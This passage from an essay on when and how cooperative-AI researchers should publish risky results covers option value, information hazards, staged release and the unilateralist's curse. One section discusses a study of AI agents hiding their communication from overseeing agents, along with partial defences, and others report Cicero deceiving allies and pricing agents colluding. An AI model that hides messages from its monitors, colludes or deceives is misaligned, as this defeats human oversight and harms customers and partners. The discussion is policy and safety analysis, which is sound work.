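She could instead wait a year, which would reduce the benefit of publishing a safe method from 10 to 8. If she learns during that year whether the method is safe, she publishes only if it is, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. If she learns nothing, she faces the same risk for a smaller benefit, and publishing has an expected value of only 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 30 = 0.4. The delay alone lowers the expected value by 1.6 points, and learning whether the method is safe raises it by 6.

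With full learning, waiting is the better choice even if the delay destroys much of the benefit. If a fraction *k* of the original 10 points remains, waiting is worth 8*k*, which is more than 2 when *k* is above a quarter.

But this assumes that nobody else publishes the method while she waits. If another group publishes it the day after she decides to hold it back, everyone faces the gamble she was trying to avoid. That gamble is worth 2, the same as if she had published, so she loses the 4.4 points she hoped to gain by waiting. If the other group publishes at the end of the year without having learned whether the method is safe, the outcome is worth only 0.4, and she would have done better to publish at once.

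In practice, she may learn only part of what she needs to know, and another group may publish. Let *c* be the chance that a year's work would expose a harmful method, and *r* the chance that another group publishes at the end of the year regardless. Assume that the two are independent and that a safe method never looks harmful. Waiting reduces the expected benefit by 1.6 points. It avoids the 6 points of expected harm only if the work exposes the danger and nobody else publishes. So waiting is better when 1.6 is less than 6 × *c* × (1 − *r*).

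| What happens during the year | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The truth comes out and nobody else publishes | 6.4 | Wait |
| A harmful method has a 50% chance of exposure; nobody else publishes | 3.4 | Wait |
| The truth comes out; another group has a 50% chance of publishing | 3.4 | Wait |
| Both chances are 50% | 1.9 | Publish now, narrowly |
| The year teaches nothing, or another group is certain to publish at its end | 0.4 | Publish now |

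There is still a good case for waiting if only one of these obstacles is present, but not if both are. False alarms also weaken the case for waiting. Suppose nobody else will publish and the tests catch half of the harmful methods, but they also wrongly flag a quarter of the safe ones as harmful. Waiting is then worth 1.8, which is less than publishing now.

Abandoning the method is worth 0, which is less than the value in any row of the table. The option value argument supports delaying a decision to make a better one, not dropping every project that might do harm.

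Being first matters for the researcher's career, so the fear that someone else is about to publish gives her a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with the public good. She may well overestimate *r* as a result.

Some people will reject the example because it measures every loss on the same scale. Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversible harm, in which people lose something different in kind from anything they could get in exchange, as when a species dies out. A permanent loss of human control over AI might be a harm of this sort. This view doesn't by itself determine how much to give up to avoid such a loss, but it is a reason to distrust a calculation in which enough small benefits outweigh the loss.

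### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the forest arrives over time, whether or not anyone cuts it down. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. The assumption often doesn't hold in cooperative AI. Researchers who withhold a negotiating method for a year may learn nothing more about its safety, because finding out what people will do with it requires letting some of them use it.

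*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. People learn both as time passes and as they use the technology on a larger scale, but they can't reduce the scale again. Waiting delays the benefits if the technology is good, but scaling up to learn sooner risks locking in a bad one.

A firm in this model decides how fast to scale up, and it may be less cautious than society would like because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it captures much of the gain. It may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping the scale the firm may reach by each date and revising the cap as information comes in. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would go if it controlled the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society is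 no worse off when a firm goes more slowly than the cap allows. Such a firm has usually seen a reason to keep its options open. Among the rules that give the best guaranteed result, this revisable cap is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels.

The result is a theorem about a simplified world, and no regulator currently caps cooperative AI research in this way. But it suggests that researchers would do better to ask how much they can learn from a step small enough to limit the damage than to ask whether to wait. A researcher might begin with weak models in simple games, then try stronger ones, then run a trial with a few users on a server she controls. This approach is hardest to apply to publication, which makes a result known to a handful of people available to everyone at once unless the researcher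 releases it in stages.

Suppose the researcher in the earlier example offers her method only through her own server and would notice trouble in time to limit the harm to 5 points instead of 30. If this reversible trial still brings the full benefit, starting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, more than the 6.4 from waiting a year to learn the whole truth. A smaller trial would bring less benefit at first, but it could also provide information that waiting never would.

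### Hard to foresee early, hard to change late

Small steps help only if somebody notices the problem while it is still small. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980 why this is difficult. Early on, people can still control a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

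Sandbrink and colleagues point out that differential progress needs both foresight and control over timing. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that people tend to have one when they lack the other. A researcher choosing a thesis topic has almost complete control over her work but almost no idea what it will lead to. Ten years later, the consequences may be obvious, but thousands of companies may already have built the method into their products.

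Sandberg thinks risks are easier to foresee when they follow from a defining feature of the technology, when progress comes in small increments, or when the technology spreads slowly. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could see that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Credible commitment is fairly similar. A device that binds an agent to whatever it announces can also bind it to a threat, which is obvious without waiting for an accident. The harms of theory of mind depend much more on who has the skill and whom they use it on, so early judgements about it deserve less confidence.

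*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge didn't think his dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling explain that he recommended making decisions that are easy to correct instead of trying to predict every effect. He thought decision-makers should keep several technical options open and prefer technologies whose mistakes can be found and fixed quickly and at low cost. If they can't tell in advance how much a fix would cost, they should favour options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less if they have to abandon one. He also advised against decisions that can't be taken in small steps.

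For AI agents, this advice favours a service that its operator can change over weights that anyone can copy. It also favours a market with several bargaining protocols over one where every firm depends on the same protocol. However, a single standard is usually cheaper to run and makes it easier for agents from different firms to deal with each other.

*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) points out a further catch, which is that people need some idea of what they may later want to change in order to design a flexible technology. A company might build its negotiating agents so that it can switch off their ability to make threats, but that would be no use if the main problem turned out to be sellers' agents keeping prices high without communicating.

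### Delay can be irreversible too

So far, the example has assumed that waiting reduces the benefit by a fifth, but the loss could be far greater. Suppose the researcher's method makes breakdowns in bargaining between AI agents less harmful. If she publishes now, developers can build it into the agents they are about to release. If she waits a year, they will have released those agents without it, and other firms will have designed their systems around those agents. If only 1 of the 10 points of benefit is left by then, waiting is worth at most 0.8, compared with 2 for publishing now. She should publish now even if she would learn everything about the risks by waiting.

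Historical evidence suggests that protection loses much of its value when it arrives late. Sandberg says safety technologies are often ineffective when developers add them late in a project, and he thinks this is even truer of safety in organisations. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with code locks to prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces resented the locks, took many years to adopt them properly, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

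Withholding knowledge can have lasting effects too. The American government can order inventors to keep a patent application secret on national security grounds. According to research Sandberg cites, these orders kept inventions out of the public domain but also reduced later invention and commercial use, even after the government lifted them. Holding back a paper for a year may therefore delay progress by more than a year, because the people who would have built on it may by then be working on something else.

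If only careful researchers delay their work, careless ones will set the standards and supply the methods that companies adopt. The field then advances more slowly overall and in a worse direction. This is probably the most troubling objection to a general policy of waiting, because the policy would mostly delay researchers who are already careful.

Slower scaling gives others time to make a technology safer, through new institutions as well as new research, a benefit that this argument can obscure. When Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to include this benefit, a bad technology can become a good one while people wait, though less easily once its scale is large. So delaying an offensive skill can help differential progress, but delaying the protection against that skill sets it back.

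Even a useful delay should eventually end. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that postponing advanced AI by another year might reduce total risk by giving alignment research more time. But if each further year of research achieves less than the one before, the yearly gain will at some point fall below the yearly risk that someone creates another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

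The same reasoning applies to a single paper. Suppose the benefit in the earlier example falls steadily from 10 to 8 over the year, so that each three months of delay reduces the benefit by 0.4 points on average. If the first three months of testing have a 60% chance of exposing a harmful method, they avoid 3.6 points of expected harm, far more than the benefit lost. If the next nine months would raise that chance only to 70%, they would avoid another 0.6 points of harm but lose 1.2 points of benefit. The researcher should therefore publish after three months if she has found nothing wrong. She can't know these figures in advance, but she can set a date for the decision and write down what she hopes to learn by then.

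### When caution means waiting

Both publishing and waiting can do permanent harm, so researchers can't "err on the side of caution" without a way to tell which option is more cautious. Sunstein made this objection in general terms in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He criticised the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. He argued that this principle "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so it forbids both strict regulation and the absence of regulation.

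In his 2008 essay, Sunstein applied the point to irreversible harm. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions may avoid permanent damage to the climate, but the money spent on new equipment cannot be recovered, and greater reliance on nuclear power could also cause permanent damage. He writes that people often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Economists have used uncertainty about the climate to argue both for investing sooner and for investing later. Sunstein thought the likely losses from climate change justified investing more right away, and that waiting to learn more makes sense only when little is lost by it.

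This doesn't defeat milder versions of precaution. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein also defends extra precautions against the worst outcomes in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), partly because people tend to give catastrophic losses too little weight. The foundation's advice is closer to these versions, since it applies to directions that might increase risk and doesn't require proof that a project is harmless. But it mentions only the irreversible effects of going ahead, so a researcher who followed it literally could delay a protective tool without considering the harm the delay might cause.

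The case for waiting is strongest for something like a new method that lets an AI agent prove to strangers that it will carry out its threats. The harm could be severe, the method would be hard to withdraw, and a few months of work might show whether it can be limited to promises. If no other group is close to the same result, little is lost by waiting. The researcher should still plan how to use the time, since an unpublished method doesn't become safer by itself.

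There is little reason to delay publishing a study of whether AI models already on sale collude. The study gives the models no new skill, and customers may be overpaying in the meantime. If the worst outcome is a loss of 5 points instead of 30, publishing now is worth 7 points, by the same calculation as for the reversible trial. A short check for mistakes is sensible, but a year's wait would be hard to justify as caution.

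The hardest case is a powerful method that several groups are about to discover, as may happen with opponent shaping. The harm could be serious, but one researcher could do little to prevent it by staying silent. She might do more good by using her head start to develop a defence for simpler learners and publish that first. She could also have chosen a different project at the outset, when she would have lost almost nothing by switching. But she also knew least then about where the work would lead, so caution at the outset will sometimes mean giving up projects that would have turned out well.

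## Deciding what to publish and in what form

Publishing is hard to undo, but a researcher can choose what to release, to whom and when. The right choice depends on how the publication could cause harm. Withholding the code, for example, doesn't help if the idea alone is dangerous.

### How true information causes harm

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) divides these risks into many types, and a few of them cover most of what could go wrong with a paper on cooperative AI.

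A data hazard is specific information that could be used to cause harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or working code for an agent that exploits simpler learners. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable team can work them out. Merely showing that something is possible can also help others achieve it. If a group announced that its AI agent could prove to strangers that it was bound to carry out a threat, others would start looking for the method even if the group withheld it.

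An attention hazard can arise even if the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a publication that points out the most effective ones saves them the search. A paper ranking the ways AI agents could extort money from people would save them that search even if it contained nothing new. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

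A publication can also speed up rivals. Bostrom discusses a country that is far ahead in military technology but can keep only about one generation of weapons secret. If it develops new generations faster, its rivals may follow faster, and everyone reaches more destructive weapons sooner. The country may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The same could be true of a company that is sure it has a large lead in AI agents that negotiate.

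Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of sharing information. A determined reader could find some hazard in almost any paper, so a researcher also needs a way to judge which hazards matter.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The same paper can help people misuse a technology and help others stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which effect is larger. It considers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so its framework covers only part of the decision.

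Publishing a result most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". It does little for attackers who would have found the result anyway or who couldn't use it even after reading the paper.

Suppose 100 people would like to use a new method to cheat other people's AI agents. Ten could work it out themselves, 30 could use it only if someone published it, and 60 couldn't use it at all. If each person who can use it does 1 unit of harm a year, withholding the method leads to 10 units a year and publishing it leads to 40. But publication may lead to a defence that stops a fraction *d* of the attacks, leaving 40(1 − *d*) units. Publication reduces the harm only if *d* is above 75%. If 30 people could have worked the method out and only ten needed the paper, any *d* above 25% would be enough.

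The defence also takes time. Suppose it stops 80% of attacks but arrives six months after publication. In the first year, attackers do 20 units of harm before it arrives and 4 afterwards, compared with 10 over the whole year if the researchers stay silent. After that, publication prevents 2 units of harm a year, so it takes another seven years to make up for the extra 14. Warning the defenders privately might do better than either publishing or staying silent. Even if the resulting defence stopped only 60% of attacks, just ten people would be attacking, and they would do 4 units of harm a year.

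Fields differ greatly in whether a defence exists and can spread. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, which is a good reason to publish such flaws once the maker has had time to respond. In 2003, by contrast, a computer security researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was for owners to replace their master-key systems.

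Shevlane and Dafoe think the weaknesses that AI exploits are often like flaws in physical locks, which are harder to fix than flaws in software. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which works because people recognise each other by voice. A software update can't change that habit, and most people wouldn't want to lose it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

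This concern applies strongly to cooperative AI because the field studies trust, promises and threats, which people can't easily give up. However, the target of an attack may be an AI agent rather than a person. If a paper shows that a company's negotiating agent gives in to empty threats, the company can retrain it and update every copy. Publishing a weakness in AI agents is therefore easier to justify than publishing a method that works on people.

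Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, common among researchers, that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If five groups find the same dangerous method, they can face a social dilemma in which each publishes because it expects the others to, even though all five would rather the method stayed unpublished.

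This advice conflicts with the counterfactual reasoning in earlier sections, where the chance that someone else would publish reduced the value of waiting. Both approaches are useful in some cases. An organisation setting a policy should ask what it wants the field to do, since others may copy it. A researcher who knows for certain that an equivalent paper will appear next week achieves little by holding hers back, but people are often much less certain than that.

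### A paper on secret collusion

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), by Motwani and colleagues, is a practical example of these questions. It studies how AI agents could hide their communication from other agents, including any meant to oversee them.

Skilled attackers could probably have worked out much of this without the paper. Researchers had already published methods for hiding information in the output of generative AI, some with mathematical guarantees of security, and open-source software for experimenting with them was available. The paper mainly added the connection to AI agents working under supervision, so it is more of an idea and attention hazard than a data hazard.

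A company that wanted its pricing agents to collude without leaving evidence might use such a method. But some of the models in Lee's simulated market kept prices high without communicating, so a cartel may not need one. Language models also learn from published papers, so a future model could pick up both the method and the weaknesses of the defences against it. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework doesn't cover this, because their attackers are people who read the research. AI developers could leave such papers out of the training data, but discussions of them elsewhere would be harder to remove.

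The defenders include any developer who assumes that a conversation between agents is harmless because it looks harmless. The largest companies might have discovered the problem themselves, and a researcher could have warned them privately. But universities and small firms also build systems with several agents, and no private warning would have reached them all.

The available defences are all incomplete. A developer can have another system reword the messages between its agents, restrict what the agents may send, or judge the agents by their actions instead of their messages. It can impose these measures on its own platform, but protecting agents is much harder when they belong to different companies and communicate over the open internet.

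The case for publishing a finding like this is fairly strong, because the underlying methods were already public and many defenders didn't know they had a problem. Releasing a polished tool that sets up hidden channels is much harder to justify, since it would mainly help people who couldn't build one themselves. The case for publishing the finding would also be weaker if the method were new, easy to use and impossible to disrupt.

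### Between full release and silence

Different parts of a publication can be useful to different people. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a new scientific insight matters most to highly skilled groups that almost found it themselves. Code matters more to people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and a model's weights matter most to those who can't afford to train one. Researchers therefore need to decide what to withhold based on whom they are worried about.

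| Choice | What it can achieve | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out details | Less skilled attackers can't repeat the work | Skilled ones can fill the gap, and reviewers can't check the result |
| Delay publication | Defenders have time to prepare | Nobody uses the time, or someone else publishes |
| Withhold code | Attackers have to write their own | Someone else writes and releases it |
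| Withhold weights | Attackers have to pay for training | Training gets cheaper, or another group releases a similar model |
| Tell affected parties first | They can fix the problem before attackers hear of it | It is unclear who they are, or they ignore the warning |
| Publish only the defence | Defenders get help without a recipe for the attack | The defence reveals the attack, or attackers learn to evade it |

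Withholding code protects less than it did in 2020, because AI systems have become much better at turning a written description into a working program. Most of the remaining protection comes from leaving out the method or, for models that are expensive to train, withholding the weights.

Developers can also let people use a model without giving them a copy. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues describe "structured access", in which the developer restricts what each user can do with the model. Outside researchers could test a negotiating agent this way.

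To warn defenders first, researchers need to know whom to tell. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose that the US government appoint a coordinator to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities. The coordinator would pass important reports to government agencies and companies that could respond before the public heard about them. The definition of dangerous capabilities they borrow covers AI that evades human oversight by deception, so it would probably include secret collusion. The proposal fits much of cooperative AI less well, because nobody is responsible for fixing weaknesses such as people's tendency to give in to credible threats, whereas a software maker can fix a flaw in its product.

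Even publishing only a defence can help attackers. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to study how to detect it. When they filtered Grover's articles through their detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of these new articles. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make a detector freely available.

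#### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, is the best-known attempt at partial release in AI. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but withheld the weights of its larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It then released the larger versions in stages and called the policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

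Two master's students at Brown University recreated OpenAI's GPT-2 and published their version to show that partial release was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

This doesn't show whether the delay was a mistake. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or misuse may have been hard to detect. The students' success shows that withholding weights couldn't keep the model from capable people for long, but it is weak evidence about the many people who couldn't have copied the model. The delay gave researchers several months to study the smaller versions and only modestly inconvenienced everyone else. It also showed that a company could announce a result without releasing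 everything at once, which matters more for later, more dangerous models.

#### Cicero in 2022

Meta took a more open approach with Cicero, an AI agent that plays Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players negotiate in private and make non-binding promises. Cicero played 40 online games against people and scored more than twice the human average. Meta published the work in *Science* in November 2022 and released the code, but asked researchers to apply for access to the data from human games.

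Meta tried to make Cicero largely honest with the players it spoke to. Peter Park and colleagues later examined Cicero's games and argued that it broke agreements and deceived its allies, in one case planning the deception in advance. In 2024, another group ran about two dozen new games with people and concluded that Cicero won through strategy much more than through persuasion. Without access to the agent and its games, outsiders couldn't have done this work, and Meta's account would have been much harder to dispute.

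Releasing Cicero's code probably carried only modest risk, because the agent relied on a planning system built for one board game, Diplomacy. Someone who wanted an agent to deceive people in business negotiations would have had to rebuild most of the system. The general idea of combining a language model with strategic planning was easier to transfer, and withholding the code wouldn't have kept that idea secret.

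### What rivals learn about each other

A publication can change how carefully rivals behave even if they learn no new method from it, because it reveals how far ahead its authors are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model this effect mathematically in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. The published version covers powerful military technologies in general, but an earlier version was about races for advanced AI.

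Two states compete to build a dangerous technology. State *i* has a capability *x*ᵢ, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *k*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ. Its chance of beating state *j* is

*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) + *e*^(*mk*ⱼ)).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead in performance is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 60% of the time if *m* is 2 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10.

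The winner uses the technology, which succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins and succeeds, where *η* measures the enmity between them. If *η* is close to 1, losing is almost as bad as a disaster, so a state will accept a lot of danger to avoid losing.

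Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows any capabilities, each knows only its own, or both know both. The effect of knowing a rival's capability is easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. A state that knows only its own capability then chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *η*), up to a maximum of 1. If both capabilities are known, the leader chooses its lead divided by *η*, again up to 1. With *η* at 0.9, the chance of disaster is:

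| Capabilities of the two states | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.95 and 0 | 50% | 0% |

When the states know they are equal, each can win by being slightly less safe than the other, so both keep cutting safety until none is left. The stronger state can be careful without losing if both know that the weaker one is too far behind to catch up. For a leader at 0.95, knowing the gap reduces the risk only if the lead is more than 0.45.

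The danger falls when luck matters more, because cutting safety then gives less of an advantage. If two equally capable states know they are equal, the payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(*mη*), capped at 1. With *η* still at 0.9, the chance of disaster is 78% when *m* is 10, 56% when *m* is 5 and zero when *m* is 2.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then average over all the capabilities the states might have. With *η* at 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, making capabilities public increases the risk if *m* is above about 6 and reduces it if *m* is lower. On average, a state that doesn't know even its own capability is never more dangerous than one that knows only its own. In all three situations, the risk rises with greater enmity and when the loser's safety choices have more influence on the outcome, for example because both states run dangerous tests along the way.

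Two Cold War cases illustrate the model's results. In the late 1950s, the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented some of the race. By contrast, the public launch of the Sputnik satellite prompted the Americans to speed up by showing them that they were narrowly behind. These cases make both effects believable, but they were chosen as illustrations and don't test the model.

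The model has important limits. States can't choose what to reveal, spy on each other or make agreements, and they make a single decision about safety instead of adjusting as the race goes on. Both states also know *m*, which nobody has measured for AI. A ranking of companies' negotiating agents could therefore make the companies more careful or more reckless, depending on the value of *m*.

The model also keeps capabilities fixed, but a paper that explains a method can raise the weaker side's capability. In the extreme case, publishing the leader's method could move two rivals from the bottom row of the table to the top, turning a safe race into a certain disaster. Announcing a large lead without explaining how to close it would be much less dangerous. This is a reason to decide separately whether to announce the lead and whether to publish the method, though the announcement may itself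 be an idea hazard.

### Standing policies

Some organisations have general rules so that researchers don't have to decide from scratch for every paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on the theory of AI alignment, announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. It feared that some results could speed up dangerous AI, and it wanted its researchers to think freely without first asking whether each idea would be safe to share. Two years later, MIRI said that the research it had begun under this approach had largely failed. Outsiders had seen little of the work, so they couldn't correct it early or learn much from its failure.

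Conjecture, an AI company in London, published a policy on information hazards in 2022. The policy classes each project as secret, private or public, and only named people know about the secret ones. It is less restrictive than MIRI's rule, since some projects are public from the start. It also makes clear to staff whom they can talk to about a project, which matters because people can leak an idea in conversation long before anyone writes a paper.

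The largest companies have also become more cautious about publishing, partly for commercial reasons. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on AI capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. Around the same time, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish and was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. According to the report, DeepMind did this mainly to protect its competitive position, and had also stopped a paper that compared its model unfavourably with a rival's. DeepMind said that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

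A rule against publishing can protect the public, a company's profits or its reputation, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Wasil and colleagues worried that companies would publish too much, since papers attract investors and talented staff. The report about DeepMind suggests that commercial pressure can also lead companies to withhold papers. An organisation that restricts publication for safety should therefore state which harms justify withholding a paper and when it will reconsider. It should also give people outside the product teams a say.

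Researchers who hold back a result out of caution also need some protection, because they may lose credit for it. Wasil and colleagues propose storing such results in private repositories that record the date. Researchers could then keep a method private and still prove they had the result first if another group later published it.

### The case for openness

Secrecy can also reduce safety, because other researchers can't find mistakes in work they haven't seen. Cooperative AI needs this kind of checking because so many of its results depend on the details of an experiment. For example, experiments by other groups showed that the collusion Lee studied depends on more than the choice of model. If these groups had kept their results private, a regulator might have banned one company's model without fixing the problem.

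A group that withholds its prompts and code makes its findings much harder to trust, because other researchers need more than the paper to replicate them. The group could let selected outsiders repeat the work privately, but it would then be choosing who checks its findings.

Open publication also spreads the benefits of research. If only a few companies have good methods for detecting manipulation or bargaining without conflict, their customers and smaller competitors have to rely on their goodwill. In cooperative AI, harm often comes from such gaps in ability. Wasil and colleagues favour keeping dangerous knowledge in fewer hands, but concede that this could be undesirable if the leading companies aren't responsible.

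Openness can also speed up defence, as it often does with software flaws. A public warning may reach someone with a better idea whom the researcher would not have thought to warn privately. This argument is strongest when many people could help find a solution and weakest when only a few companies can implement one.

Researchers don't have to release every kind of work in the same way to get these benefits. They have little reason to hold back the theory of safe Pareto improvements, because parties need to understand and trust such an arrangement before they can use it together. Tests for collusion should mostly be public too, though their designers can keep some test cases private. For a general opponent-shaping method, a researcher could publish the results but give the code only to groups that agree to keep it private. The case for withholding a method altogether, like the case for waiting,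 is strongest when the method gives AI agents a new way to make threats credible.

A researcher has to decide what to publish, and in what form, before the first public draft appears. If she waits until a conference asks for a statement of the paper's possible harms, the method may already be online. Asking colleagues earlier can help, provided she shares only as much of the method as they need to judge it.

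## Asking peers before acting

Consulting safety-oriented peers, as the Cooperative AI Foundation advises, can catch ordinary mistakes. It is also useful when several groups could each publish the same result, because the most optimistic group in effect decides for all of them, and its judgement is the most likely to be too favourable.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five research groups each find a method that lets an AI agent prove it will carry out its threats, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each group wants what is best for everyone, but has a 20% chance of wrongly judging the method safe and publishing it. If the groups judge independently, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 67%, and the groups that stay silent can't undo the publication.

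If the five groups vote and follow the majority, the method gets out only if at least three of them are wrong. The chance of that is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 6%. Each group is still as likely to misjudge the method as before, but one group's mistake is no longer enough to release it.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and modeled it more generally. An initiative has a true value *V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of *N* agents sees *V* plus a random error, and acts if the total is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*, an agent holds back from a harmful initiative with probability *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. With *V* at −1 and normally distributed errors with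 a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts 16% of the time. With four agents, at least one acts about 50% of the time, and with five, 58%.

The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins, and so often pays too much, even if the bidders' estimates are accurate on average. In the same way, even when nobody is selfish or biased, a group's average opinion of a project may be about right while its most favourable opinion is far too high, and the gap grows with the size of the group.

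Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

The case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is closer to a researcher's position, because silence also seemed dangerous to him. In 1939, he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell nobody, though he assumed, correctly, that other scientists were finding the same thing. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which started the British atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may still be too soon to say whether he made the wrong choice.

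### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should act alone less often, just enough to keep the group as a whole from acting too often. They discuss three ways of doing this, which differ greatly in what they require.

The groups could share their data and reasoning. This works well if they disagree because one group knows something the others don't, for example because it has tested whether the method can be limited to promises. But the groups have to know about each other, and they need a way to talk without spreading the result they are worried about. They may also still disagree after they have all seen the same evidence.

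A group that can't contact the others can instead adjust its own threshold for acting. Careful bidders avoid the winner's curse by asking what an item is probably worth if their estimate is the highest, then lowering their bid. A research group can likewise ask how good publication would be if every other group had decided against it.

Suppose the true values of projects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and errors in estimating them are distributed the same way. If only one agent can act, it should do so whenever its estimate is positive. If two agents can act, each should do so only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four the threshold is 1. Taken alone, an estimate of 0.54 implies an expected true value of 0.27, because on average half of the estimate is error. But the agent's choice matters only if the other agent has decided not to act, so the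 other's estimate must also have been below 0.54. Taking that into account lowers the expected value from 0.27 to zero.

In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out that agents who have only a yes-or-no signal may do best to act on a favourable one only some of the time. Suppose harmful and safe methods are equally common and matter equally, and each of five groups has a signal that is right 75% of the time. If every group publishes whenever its signal is favourable, harmful methods get out 76% of the time and safe ones almost always. If each publishes after only 43% of favourable signals, harmful methods get out 43% of the time and safe ones 86%, which is better overall. Few researchers would decide at random, but the example shows that restraint can help even when the groups never speak to each other.

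Adjusting a threshold requires a rough idea of how many others could act and how reliable everyone's judgement is. Bostrom and colleagues think people will usually be unable to do the full calculation.

The third way is to leave the decision to someone else while keeping one's own opinion, or as they put it, "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule for picking a single decision-maker works. If the five groups let the one with the tallest leader decide, the chance that the harmful method gets out falls from 67% to 20%. A majority vote does better because it uses everyone's judgement. Groups can also defer to existing rules or agree to make new ones. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where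 attendees agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Deference works only if everyone who could act takes part. If four groups accept the result of the vote but the fifth publishes whenever it thinks the method is safe, the risk rises from 6% to 22%. A researcher who can't organise a vote can still imagine one and publish only if she thinks most of the others would agree. This helps as long as she realises she is more optimistic than they are.

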